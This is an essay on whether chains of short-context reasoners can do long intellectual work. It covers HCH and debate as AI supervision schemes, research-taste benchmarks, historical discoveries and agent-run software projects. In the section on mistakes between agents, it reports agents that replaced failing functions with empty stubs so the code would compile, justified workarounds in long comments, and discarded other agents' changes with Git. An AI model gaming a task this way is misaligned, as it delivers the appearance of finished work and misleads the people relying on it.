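A beginner might ask these questions, though, and better ones exist. On the second problem, it helps a lot to ask whether there is a vector that T only multiplies by some number λ. Such a vector always exists in an odd number of dimensions. T² + T + I then multiplies it by λ² + λ + 1, which equals (λ + ½)² + ¾ and is never zero, so applying T² + T + I repeatedly can't turn the vector into zero. Harth accepts that the right questions might solve a hard problem quickly, but the person with the problem usually doesn't know them yet.

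He finds it more plausible that each answer adds a share c of the progress made so far, because people ask better questions as they understand more. A chess player who has studied several lines may notice that one enemy bishop can trap her queen in most of them. She can then ask how to deal with the bishop, which wouldn't have occurred to her at the start. If progress starts at 1, then after t answers it is

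f(t) = f(t − 1) + c · f(t − 1) = (1 + c)^t

Suppose the node gets an answer every three minutes and each adds 10% to her progress. Her twenty answers multiply her progress by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Suppose the lone thinker spends a minute on each question and, without helpers, gains only a thousandth as much from it. After 100,000 questions, or about ten months of full-time work, she has multiplied her progress by 1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000.

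In this model, there is a limit to the problems the tree can solve, and adding more layers doesn't raise it. If a problem requires a tenfold gain in understanding, the reasoner working on it runs out of time even if every answer she receives is perfect, and she passes a poor answer to the nodes above her.

Nobody has measured c, and it can't stay constant forever. At a constant c, a hundred years of full-time work would allow 12 million small steps and multiply progress by a number with 522 digits. Harth describes getting stuck, when the next useful question takes a long time to find. The result also depends on how much each helper's answer adds. If each one added 65% instead of 10%, the node's twenty answers would produce as much progress as the 100,000 small steps.

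But his conclusion holds without exponential growth. If each answer instead added a fixed amount, 0.1 for the node and 0.0001 for the lone thinker, the node would gain 2 in her hour and the lone thinker would gain 10 in her ten months. With either kind of growth, the lone thinker catches up after 19,000 to 20,000 steps, or a little over 300 hours. Harth's argument depends only on the lone thinker being able to keep asking questions after the node has to stop.

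### Asking what to ask

Harth argues that if a node doesn't know what to ask next and asks a helper, the helper will be no better able to decide. Good questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, so finding the best questions in advance should be about as hard as solving the problem. When Harth planned his own essays, he began with two questions that turned out to be poor, and he learned this only by writing a post on each. Asking for advice halfway through is also difficult, because the node first has to explain what she has already worked out.

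He may well be right about the best questions, but a node can often manage with decent ones. She can also replace some of the back-and-forth by trying several questions at once. If she has ten candidates, she can give each to a helper with an hour and a tree of her own, then continue with whichever line got furthest. Some helpers would have written Harth's two abandoned posts while others tried something else. This takes a great deal of work but little of the node's own time. It works only if she can tell from ten short reports which line is promising, perhaps before any helper has solved anything.

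### Carrying on from the record

Another reply is to remove the one-hour limit by letting a successor continue from the node's stored workspace when her time is up. A thousand successors with twenty questions each can go back and forth 20,000 times, and the chain can continue indefinitely. That would solve the alternating problem and leave only the translation problem.

Harth's model shows roughly how much understanding such a chain could lose at each handover and still advance. Twenty questions in an hour multiply progress by 6.7, so the chain advances if each successor recovers more than about 15% of her predecessor's understanding from the record. If each recovers half, ten hours multiply progress by about 185,000. But reading takes time, as it did in Ought's relay. If it takes three-quarters of the hour, only five questions fit, and they multiply progress by 1.6. Each successor then has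 to recover more than 62% for the chain to advance.

A workspace should preserve more information than a short answer would, because it includes the side remarks that a helper would have left out of her reply. A successor who wants advice can also pass on a pointer to the workspace instead of describing the work so far. But the workspace is less likely to convey a sense of which questions are promising, so a successor might have all her predecessor's findings and still choose worse questions.

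### Novices with a textbook

Harth predicted with 85% confidence that Ought would not demonstrate something like solving the hardest exercise in a textbook with a version of strong HCH, if each person was new to the textbook's subject and had at most 30 minutes. Before writing his essays, he would have said 50–60%. He had no inside knowledge. In *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, Harth (2020) contrasts Ought's team, which had worked on the subject for several years, with himself, a single person who had just finished a master's degree.

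There seems to have been no such demonstration since, and no serious attempt that failed. The prediction would come true even if nobody tried, so the lack of a demonstration is weak evidence that the task is impossible. Testing this with language models would be difficult, because a current model has probably learned the subject of any ordinary textbook in training.

Harth is more hopeful about debate, another proposal for supervising AI, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In the ideal form he considers, one debater gives an answer and supports it with several claims. The other challenges one of the claims, and the first explains it in more detail. They continue until the judge can check a single statement. The debaters choose how to divide up the argument, so the judge doesn't have to find good questions herself. In the proof about T, she might only have to check that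 λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, which she can do with school algebra, without knowing what "nilpotent" means.

The judge may still lack a skill that she has no time to learn. Harth thinks that following an argument requires only a limited set of skills, since formal logic can break any proof into a few kinds of step. He gave ideal debate about a 60% chance of working. A report on debate experiments had discouraged him somewhat, because honest debaters had trouble telling which of their opponent's claims contained the lie. Debate also depends on one of the systems being able to find the proof, so the debaters' training has to solve the problem of choosing questions.

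### Research taste in language models

Researchers call the ability to make such choices research taste. *TastyBench* distinguishes strategic taste, which is choosing which problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. If models can learn either kind from many examples, every node could start with judgement that it has no time to develop itself.

Some kinds of taste are fairly easy to test. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which a model predicts which of two ideas with the same goal will do better on a set of benchmarks. Researchers can find the right answer by implementing both. According to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models with only 8 billion parameters can be trained to beat leading models at a similar task, and some of the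 skill carries over to benchmarks outside language processing.

Other tests use citations. In *TastyBench*, leading models were poor at predicting how fast papers would gather citations, but the benchmark's developers suspected that citation speed was a flawed measure of taste. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers to predict which paper in each pair had more citations. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after the training data ended. The researchers then used a smaller judge of this kind to reward a model for proposing good follow-up ideas. A panel of three other language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. This shows that training made the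 ideas more appealing to language models, but nobody carried them out to see whether they would work.

Models have done worse at matching the judgement of experienced researchers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in which one researcher was confident that one proposal was much better. Other researchers agreed with these choices about 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, but only 48% when it reasoned briefly. Nearly all the other models scored close to chance. Models tended to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it.

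The researchers found the task hard too. Before discussing the proposals, they agreed on 53% of comparisons between proposals for the same question. After discussion, they agreed on 49% overall, but on 68% of those where a researcher was strongly confident. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought this too little for a considered opinion. That is a reasonable criticism of the benchmark, but a short-context reasoner would also have about ten minutes.

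In Harth's model, the gains from better taste compound. Suppose each of the node's twenty choices is between a question that adds 10% to her progress and one that adds nothing. If she guesses and gets ten right, her progress grows by a factor of 2.6. If she gets twelve right, or 60%, it grows by a factor of 3.1, and with fifteen right, by a factor of 4.2.

Thinking of a good idea may be harder than choosing between two. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. The agents wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with human papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the papers' ideas only 18% as well as the papers matched each other's. They shared a paper's problem or motivation far more often than its method or research plan. Letting some agents read earlier agents' proposals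 made little difference, and groups up to 17 times larger still stayed well below the human level.

These results count against replacing long thought with breadth, at least for these agents. But matching published papers is not the same as having good ideas. Llama 4 Scout matched the most ideas but got the lowest ratings from human reviewers, who didn't know which documents came from models. On average, the reviewers rated the proposals' chances of success at 50 out of 100 and the papers' at 71. That comparison favours the papers, whose authors had presumably tried things and dropped what failed. Each agent had only twenty steps to search the literature and write, and couldn't run experiments. Harth would probably expect such agents to name a sensible problem but miss the method that people found by working on it.

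A tree could generate many proposals and have other models remove the bad ones, but those models would need to recognise a flawed method. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from conference submissions that reviewers had scored for soundness. Zhong and colleagues cite it as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound.

The evidence about carrying on from a written record is more encouraging. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a detour. It showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November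 2025 and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

These figures suggest that a newcomer with only the record can often find a sensible next step. They don't show that models generally choose better than people, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher could have done better. A person had also already chosen the problem in each case. Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in deciding which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end.

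## How long trains of thought figure in scientific and mathematical discovery

Even very good researchers can take years to recognise a dead end. Albert Einstein published the wrong equations for gravity in 1913 and didn't give them up until the autumn of 1915. His discovery may have taken much longer than it had to. So stories like his don't show that a great discovery needs one mind that stays with a problem for years, even if they make it seem obvious.

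Researchers spend those years learning what others already know, following ideas that lead nowhere, waiting for data or tools, and working through a chain of ideas in which each needs the one before. Only the chain counts as serial depth. Learning also has to happen in order, but someone who already knows the subject can skip it. Suppose a chemist spends two years learning her field, two years trying eight unsuitable catalysts for three months each, a year waiting for an instrument, and a year developing the process that works. A team that already knew the field and had the instrument could try all the catalysts at once in three months and then develop the process in a year, reducing her six years to fifteen months.

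### Einstein's eight years

In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter curves space and time, and falling objects follow the straightest paths available. The field equations give the amount of curvature that a given amount of matter produces. Einstein started from an idea he had in 1907, which linked gravity to acceleration, and presented the final equations on 25 November 1915.

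| Period | What Einstein was doing | How the time counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 to 1911 | Mostly quantum physics, though he kept thinking about gravity | Little of it was work on the theory |
| 1911 to summer 1912 | A theory of gravitational fields that don't change over time | Chain |
| August 1912 to early 1913 | Learning the mathematics of curved spaces, then finding and rejecting nearly correct equations | Learning and chain |
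| 1913 to autumn 1915 | Developing and defending the wrong equations | Wrong path, in part |
| November 1915 | Correcting the equations in four papers over three weeks | Chain |

Einstein spent little time waiting for new observations or mathematics. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and in 1907 Einstein hoped to explain it. The mathematics he needed for general relativity was in print by 1901, but he learned of it only in 1912, when he asked his old classmate Marcel Grossmann for help.

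The calculations from that winter survive in what historians call the Zurich notebook. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, follows them step by step. Einstein started from the Riemann tensor, a table of numbers that describes curvature, and wrote Grossmann's name beside it. From this he formed a smaller table, the Ricci tensor. In weak gravity its equations had to reduce to Newton's, but they contained three terms too many, and Einstein noted that these "should vanish". He found a choice of coordinates that removed them. To keep the result consistent with the conservation of energy, he then changed the equations for weak fields to

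□(h_μν − ½η_μν h) = −2κT_μν

Here T_μν describes the matter, h_μν is the slight bending that it causes, η_μν is flat spacetime, h is a sum of entries of h_μν, κ is a constant, and □ measures how the bending varies over space and time. The final theory, for fields of any strength, says

R_μν − ½g_μν R = κT_μν

where R_μν is the Ricci tensor, R is the corresponding sum and g_μν describes the geometry of spacetime. The full equations subtract half of a sum in the same way, and the weak-field version is exactly what they reduce to. Straumann wonders why Einstein didn't try the same subtraction in the full equations there and then.

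The reason was probably Einstein's mistaken conviction that space stays flat in a weak, unchanging gravitational field. His new equations implied that it curves slightly. He thought this conflicted with Newton, although the curvature makes no difference to slow-moving objects at that level of approximation. He had warned in an earlier paper that the assumption of flat space might be wrong. In June 1913, he and Grossmann published different equations in a theory known as the *Entwurf*, German for "outline". Straumann thinks the error delayed Einstein by almost three years.

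Janssen and Renn (2015), in *Arch and scaffold*, give more credit to the years Einstein spent defending the *Entwurf* equations. In that time he worked out a general way to derive field equations from a single formula, called a Lagrangian, and to check that they conserve energy. In the autumn of 1915, he kept this method but changed how he defined the gravitational field. This gave him equations he had written in the notebook three years earlier and dropped, and he could now show that they met his physical requirements. He published them on 4 November and corrected them twice that month.

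So the years Einstein spent on the wrong theory also produced part of the chain of reasoning. Notes that recorded the *Entwurf* theory only as a failure would have left out the method along with the equations. But Einstein might have developed the method much faster if he had kept the right equations in 1912, so the dates don't show how long the chain had to be.

### Whether someone could have taken over from Einstein

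Someone who had only Einstein's notebook would have struggled to follow his reasoning. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) reports that he wrote down equations without explanations or derivations, so readers have to guess his method. The historian John Norton describes a page on which Einstein shows that an object sliding freely over a curved surface follows the shortest path. This is very close to the central idea of general relativity, but nobody recognised the calculation's purpose until another historian, Tilman Sauer, worked it out. Norton says the purpose is easy to see once someone has shown you, and virtually impossible to see before that.

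Specialists still disagree about why Einstein had earlier rejected the equations he published in November 1915. Most think he built a particular choice of coordinates into the theory as a physical restriction. Norton thinks Einstein knew the choice was free, but rejected the equations because he wrongly treated coordinate systems as real things. Einstein might have settled the question by writing a sentence or two at the bottom of the page to explain his decision.

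Historians want to know what Einstein was thinking, though, whereas a successor would only have had to continue his work. A physicist who found the promising equations and had no fixed belief about flat space might have kept them. Einstein's long familiarity with the problem was sometimes a handicap. *History* (Janssen and Renn, 2015), an article about the people who helped Einstein, reports that his friend Michele Besso warned him in August 1913 that the *Entwurf* equations failed in a rotating frame of reference. Einstein ignored the warning and discovered the fault himself two years later. On 30 September 1915, he wrote to the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that he was probably in no position to find the error, because his mind kept following the same old rut, and that he needed someone with "unspoiled brain matter". Freundlich couldn't help, and Einstein solved the problem himself within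 weeks.

The mathematician David Hilbert's work is a better test of whether someone else could continue Einstein's train of thought. Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on general relativity for a week in the summer of 1915, and by 20 November he had presented field equations of his own. Janssen and Renn report that the page proofs of his paper contain the right Lagrangian. But Hilbert had also accepted Einstein's "hole argument", which seemed to show that equations of the same form in every coordinate system could not determine the gravitational field. He therefore added a restriction that the final theory doesn't have, and removed it before the paper came out in March 1916.

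Hilbert got most of the way to general relativity in under five months, working from lectures and probably from a long article Einstein wrote in 1914 to explain the theory. This is good evidence that a polished explanation can convey years of thought to someone else, though it can also convey the mistakes. But Hilbert was one of the best mathematicians alive and had months to think, so his success is weak evidence of what someone could do in a day.

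Some of Einstein's working could be reused with hardly any thought. In 1913, he and Besso calculated that the *Entwurf* theory accounted for only 18 of Mercury's 43 seconds of arc. *The Collected Papers of Albert Einstein* notes that he used the same method of successive approximation in November 1915. With the new equations it gave 43, and Hilbert congratulated him on calculating so fast. Another physicist with the 1913 pages could probably have made the same substitution, because the procedure they set out didn't depend on Einstein's judgement about which equations to try.

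### Seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem

Pierre de Fermat wrote in 1637 that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles read about this claim when he was ten and proved it in 1994. He said in *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (Raussen, 2016) that he had given up on the problem when he became a professional mathematician, because nobody had made real progress on it for a hundred years.

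He returned to it because of other people's results. In 1985, Gerhard Frey imagined that there was a solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ and used it to write down the curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

Equations of this general form define elliptic curves. According to a conjecture that went back to Yutaka Taniyama, every elliptic curve with rational coefficients comes from a modular curve, a different and more highly structured object. Frey suggested that his curve was too strange to come from one. A year later, Kenneth Ribet proved that any solution to Fermat's equation would contradict the conjecture, so proving enough of the conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

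Most of the 350 years therefore passed before the necessary tools existed. Wiles doubts that anyone in the nineteenth century could have proved the theorem, at least in the way he did. He had also learned much of what he needed before he started, since his doctoral work was on elliptic curves.

Even so, Wiles spent seven years working alone on the conjecture. At first he didn't know which branch of mathematics the answer would come from. The problem could be stated geometrically, arithmetically or analytically, and every case proved by then had relied on analysis. Wiles took the arithmetic route, partly because he knew it, and says he could have been wrong. In his account for the Shaw Prize, he writes that after five years he reduced the problem to a type of question he had studied earlier in his career. He then needed two more years to reach what he thought was a proof.

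Wiles compares a mathematician to a squirrel looking for nuts at the top of one of several very tall trees. It runs up one, loses confidence, comes down and tries another, and may never in its life get above thirty feet. If someone told it that all the other trees were empty, it would keep climbing the last one. Sharing the search among a hundred squirrels, with one on each tree, wouldn't rule out any of the trees if every squirrel had to stop at thirty feet, because the nuts are at the top. Wiles says it takes many years to build up the intuition for what a solution will depend on, and that much of this process consists of discarding what won't work.

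Wiles announced his proof in June 1993. A few months later, questions from his colleague Nick Katz led him to an error in one section. Wiles tried to repair it, eventually with his former student Richard Taylor, and in September 1994 he suddenly saw that he could get round the error by combining new results with some of his earlier attempts. Like Einstein, he needed something he had put aside. The argument that failed was also reasonable. Other mathematicians have since made similar arguments work in every neighbouring case, and nobody can yet explain why the one Wiles needed is an exception.

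Wiles's written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was clear enough for others to find a mistake he had missed, and Taylor could join late and write part of the final version with him. But Taylor had trained under Wiles and had months to work on the problem. Nobody knows whether a stranger could have continued from Wiles's private notes in 1991, because he kept the project secret.

### Darwin's notebooks

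Charles Darwin's case looks like the longest of the three, since he began his notes on how species change in 1837 and published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. The central idea took much less time. According to Darwin's journal, which de Beer cites in *Part I. First Notebook*, he opened the notebook in July 1837, after being struck for some months by South American fossils and the species of the Galapagos Islands. In a September 1838 letter quoted by the Darwin Correspondence Project, he told the geologist Charles Lyell that he had filled notebook after notebook with facts that were beginning to fall under laws.

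Two weeks later, Darwin was reading Thomas Malthus, who argued that populations tend to outgrow their food. In his entry for 28 September, transcribed in Friends of Darwin's *28-Sep-1838*, Darwin compared this pressure to a hundred thousand wedges that force creatures into the gaps in nature and push weaker ones out. He wrote that the effect must be to "sort out proper structure, & adapt it to changes". He wrote this entry about fourteen months after starting the first notebook.

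A stranger could have continued from that page far more easily than from Einstein's, because the idea takes no special mathematics and someone who knew the facts in the other notebooks could start checking which of them it explained. But the stranger would have needed the right page, and Darwin later cut pages out of his notebooks. Herbert notes in *Darwin, Malthus, and Selection* that scholars could not date Darwin's reading of Malthus until lost pages were published in 1967. Before then, they had much of the material Darwin had collected, but not his first reaction to the book that helped him explain it.

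In *Mind the Gap*, van Wyhe (2007) argues against the common claim that Darwin then held his theory back for twenty years, perhaps out of fear. He says there is no clear evidence for it and a great deal against it. Even if he is right about the motive, Darwin didn't spend those years on one long chain of thought. He wrote other books, including several volumes on barnacles, and collected evidence on pigeons, seeds, islands and much else. Many people can share that kind of work, as the barrister's assistants could divide up her emails.

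### Ideas that arrive after a break

Wiles's repair came to him suddenly, as mathematicians often say their ideas do. Henri Poincaré recalled that an important idea came to him just as he stepped onto a bus, and Jacques Hadamard later collected similar accounts. Psychologists call the time away from a problem incubation. Wiles describes it as the last stage of a long process. In his account, a person learns a theory so well that she has tried every angle, then relaxes, and finds the answer when she returns to the problem. If that is how discoveries happen, people who forget everything after fifteen minutes would seem to be at a great disadvantage.

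Memories of this kind are weak evidence, because people remember the bus ride that brought an idea and forget the hundreds that didn't. But experiments do find that putting a problem aside helps on average. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, combined 117 studies and found that it helped most on tasks that require many different ideas, and less on word and visual puzzles. A later analysis by Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, covered 52 studies and found an average benefit of 0.39 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person who had a break would score higher than a random person who didn't about 61% of the time.

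That is a modest benefit on short puzzles, and it may not apply to months of work on a proof. Its relevance to short-context reasoners also depends on why breaks help. If the mind goes on working on the problem unnoticed, a reasoner who stops existing at the end of her episode loses this work. But a break may help because it changes what is on a person's mind. In *Incubation in Problem Solving as a Context Effect*, Seabrook and Dienes tested this idea by having people search for the names of animals or of fruit and vegetables before each attempt at a set of anagrams. Someone stuck on an anagram whose answer is an animal might do better just after searching for animal names.

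If that explanation is right, a new reasoner could get the benefit of a break without taking one, since she isn't stuck on the same approaches as her predecessor. Einstein hoped for this from Freundlich. However, Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped more when people had spent longer preparing. A newcomer has little preparation, so a group might do best to give a problem to someone who has studied the subject but hasn't seen the failed attempts.

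### When a second person gets there

In 1858, Alfred Russel Wallace sent Darwin an essay containing the idea of natural selection, which he had reached independently. This shows that the discovery didn't depend on something unique to Darwin. But Wallace too had spent years collecting specimens and thinking about species, so his case doesn't show that the discovery could have been made without a long-lived mind.

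The history of Fermat's Last Theorem was closer to a relay. Taniyama had a vague conjecture, Goro Shimura refined it, André Weil made it possible to test in detail, Frey connected it to Fermat, Ribet proved the connection, and Wiles proved enough of the conjecture. Wiles didn't have to know how Frey had thought of his curve. He could use the result because other mathematicians had turned it into a precise statement with a proof, which is about as self-contained as a piece of thinking can be. But each of these mathematicians was an expert who worked on the problem for months or years. This is evidence that a line of thought can survive being passed from one person to another, as long as the handoffs are rare and happen when someone has reached a clear result.

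General relativity took Einstein years to develop, and students now learn it in a course. He remarked that, once the theory exists, "any intelligent student can grasp it without too much trouble". Suppose a physics student needs 150 hours to learn the basics. This is a tiny fraction of the time Einstein spent, because teachers have removed the wrong paths and found better explanations. But it is still 600 episodes of fifteen minutes, and the student has to remember the earlier ones to follow the later ones. She has usually also studied physics and mathematics for several years before she starts.

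### More to learn before starting

If each generation adds to what a researcher has to know, the time spent learning should keep growing. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. For *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2005), he collected the ages of 55,000 inventors and traced their patents. Over time, inventors were older at their first patent and worked in narrower specialities and larger teams. These trends held across a wide range of technologies. Jones's model also fits the longer doctorates and growing collaboration that others have found in universities.

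In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) found that Nobel Prize winners and great inventors were producing much less at young ages than their predecessors had a century earlier, and did not make up for it after middle age. The shift was closely related to the age at which people finished their doctorates. According to *The Burden of Knowledge and the Changing Landscape of Innovation* (2026), a commentary that had not yet been peer reviewed, the average age at a great invention rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

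The later start supports Yudkowsky's side. Libraries and textbooks improved enormously over that century, yet people needed more time before they could contribute. This evidence isn't conclusive, since funding or competition for jobs may also have lengthened doctorates, and Jones's explanation is just one of those that fit the data.

Larger teams and narrower specialities support the other side. As knowledge grew, researchers divided it up and found ways to work with people who knew things they didn't, as Einstein did with Grossmann. But each member still spent years in training. HCH would have to extend this division of labor from specialists who know a small field deeply to people who have only just encountered it.

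### What the dates leave open

The time a discovery took gives an upper bound on its serial depth. Wiles's chain of ideas, starting from Ribet's result, can't have required more than the roughly eight years he spent on it. The dates don't give a lower bound, because someone who made better choices might have reached the same proof through a much shorter chain. Even a perfect history of what Wiles thought each day wouldn't reveal such a chain.

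The surviving cases are also a biased sample. Science has always relied on people who remember their work from one day to the next, so its discoveries are the ones such people could make. Perhaps short-lived workers would have found other results, or other routes to the same ones, but nobody has rerun a discovery with them. Rerunning Einstein's discovery with today's physicists would prove little, because they already know the answer. A fairer test would be to train a language model only on texts written before August 1912 and give many short-lived copies of it the problem Einstein brought to Grossmann. If they failed, they could try again with the notebook.

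## Long projects by language-model agents with limited contexts

Language-model agents already finish projects far too long for any one context. An agent here is a language model that can edit files, run programs and start other agents as well as answer questions. These projects partly test whether a succession of short-context reasoners can do long work, though nobody seems to have given Einstein's problem to short-lived copies of a model.

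### How developers arrange the work

A basic version takes an evening to build with a short script and one data file, according to Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*. For a new program, it usually works like this:

1. An agent called the initializer turns the user's request into a list of features, each with a mark for whether its test passes. It also creates a progress file, a setup script and a Git repository, which stores every saved version of the code.
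2. A new agent reads these files, picks an unfinished feature, writes the code and runs the tests.
3. If the tests pass, the agent changes the mark, saves the code, adds a note to the progress file and stops.
4. The script starts another agent with an empty context, which goes back to step 2.

AI Engineer (2026) gives a web browser and a copy of the messaging program Slack as examples of what users might request. The developers chose a structured format for the feature list because their models were less likely to overwrite a list in that format.

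This is Ought's relay with the important addition of a list of remaining jobs and a test for when each is finished. Ought's players had to work out from the notes what remained to be done, whereas an agent here can ignore most of the project's history.

When no test exists, developers sometimes have another agent judge the work. Anthropic built a system with a planner, a generator that does the work and an evaluator that grades it. For the evaluator to grade something like visual design, the developer first had to replace "is this design good?" with more concrete criteria.

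Some agent designs compensate for a particular model's habits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the developers gave it a fresh context before it got there. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that such fixes can become outdated as models improve.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger project. Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript. Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in releasing it. In May 2026, he had agents translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

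The translation took 11 days. One engineer supervised about 50 workflows, which are scripts that hand out jobs to agents, and up to 64 agents worked at once. At public prices, the project would have cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he isn't neutral. But other people can inspect the result. Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, some of them from Bun.

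Sumner first spent three hours discussing with the model how to express Bun's usual Zig patterns in Rust, and the model wrote up the conclusions as a guide. Agents then went through the code and, for each piece of data that would be hard to handle in Rust, recorded in a table how long the program needs to keep it. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them.

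That stage took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and nothing worked by the end. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the agents. Once the code compiled, the agents worked on crashes and then on failed tests.

Each job was self-contained, which research questions rarely are. The old file specified exactly what the new file had to do, and compiler errors showed where to look, so an agent could fix a line without knowing what Bun was for.

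The table worked like a concept library whose entries don't depend on each other, so an agent that needed to know about one piece of data could read just one line.

Sumner doesn't say how long any single agent worked. The agents wrote 690 million tokens and saved their work 6,502 times, or about 106,000 tokens per save. Several agents usually shared the work behind each save, so each agent's train of thought was probably fairly short. The agents also read 5.9 billion tokens of new text, nearly nine for every token they wrote, and reread much more cached text. A person who had to read nine pages for each page she wrote would get little done in ten minutes, but a model reads fast enough to make this practical.

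### Mistakes between agents

When Sumner asked the agents to make all the code compile, some of them replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. This met the request as worded, but an engineer who cared about the finished program would have known the empty functions were useless. The agents, like Anna's helpers, had only the request they were given. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

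The agents also interfered with each other. Early on, several shared one copy of the code, and some ran Git commands that set aside or discarded changes the others had made. Sumner banned those commands. Christiano's scheme avoids this problem because its messages can't be changed.

A reviewer saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, an agent's code asked other software to close a connection a moment later but released the memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the mistake. The short context helped here because the reviewer had not spent an hour becoming convinced that the code was right.

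Another mistake got through because nobody had the job of acting on an agent's note. The agent translating one file didn't know how large to make certain blocks of storage, so it wrote 64 and left a comment that a later phase should put in the proper value. No one did, so Bun could store only about 270,000 file names instead of 8.4 million, and some users' projects reached the limit.

### What the tests contributed

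Bun had a large set of automated tests, which make more than a million checks on some systems. The tests were written in TypeScript, not Zig, so Sumner could run the same ones on the old and new versions. When he first ran the full set on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. He merged the new code after every test had passed on all six platforms.

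Besides catching errors, the tests recorded years of decisions about what Bun should do, in a form that an agent could use without understanding those decisions. Each failed test also gave the next agent a specific problem to fix and a way to check the fix. This kept mistakes from building up over thousands of steps, much as voting did in the Towers of Hanoi experiment.

Even so, users and developers found 19 new faults after the merge. Several came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For instance, Zig runs a command placed inside a certain kind of check, but Rust removes the equivalent check, along with the command, from the version that users receive. The fault didn't appear in the developers' version, which kept the check.

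Anthropic (2026) describes a second project, which had no such set of tests. Mike Krieger, who helps run a product group there, had hundreds of agents convert a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. To check the conversion, he chose seven realistic tasks, ran them on both programs, and treated any difference as a fault. The agents later wrote more tests and ran them for four nights, fixing what failed.

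Krieger ran the whole translation three times, throwing away the code and improving the written rules after each of the first two attempts. Sumner did something similar on a smaller scale, changing the instructions that had produced a mistake instead of correcting the code by hand. This helps with the problem of long notes, because the project keeps a short set of rules and discards the history that led to them, but it works only where starting again takes few resources.

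Both projects also had a supervisor who understood the whole program. Sumner, who was not limited to a short context as the agents were, had worked on Bun for five years. He decided how to divide the work and spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and adjusting their instructions. The projects therefore show that one person with deep understanding can direct a great many short-context reasoners, but they are much weaker evidence that the reasoners could have managed without such a person.

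The work on Bun also didn't require a very long chain of steps. Translating had to come before compiling, and compiling before testing, but dozens of agents could work at the same time within each stage. In this respect it was more like the barrister's emails than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Ten unpublished proofs

Research mathematics has no old version to copy and usually no automatic test. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. Several leading models had already tried the problems for up to 30 minutes each and solved none.

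The organisers ran the tests themselves in late May and early June. Each system received all ten problems and had 24 hours to return written proofs, with no human help. Thirty mathematicians then graded the proofs over two days without knowing which system had produced them. Two or three experts read each proof, and the editors combined their opinions into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. A proof needed only minor revisions if the referee would trust another expert to fix it without a further check.

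ChatGPT 5.5 Pro worked from a single prompt for each problem. The others were harnesses, programs that call language models many times and combine the results. In the table, a proof passes if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

| System | Passes | Tokens written | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | 18.9 million | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
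| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | 20.1 million | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | 0.5 million | $117 | 5.8 hours for nine problems |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | 78.4 million | about $1,014 | 7.8 hours |

ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, and other faults damaged some of Momus's work. Together, the systems passed seven of the ten problems.

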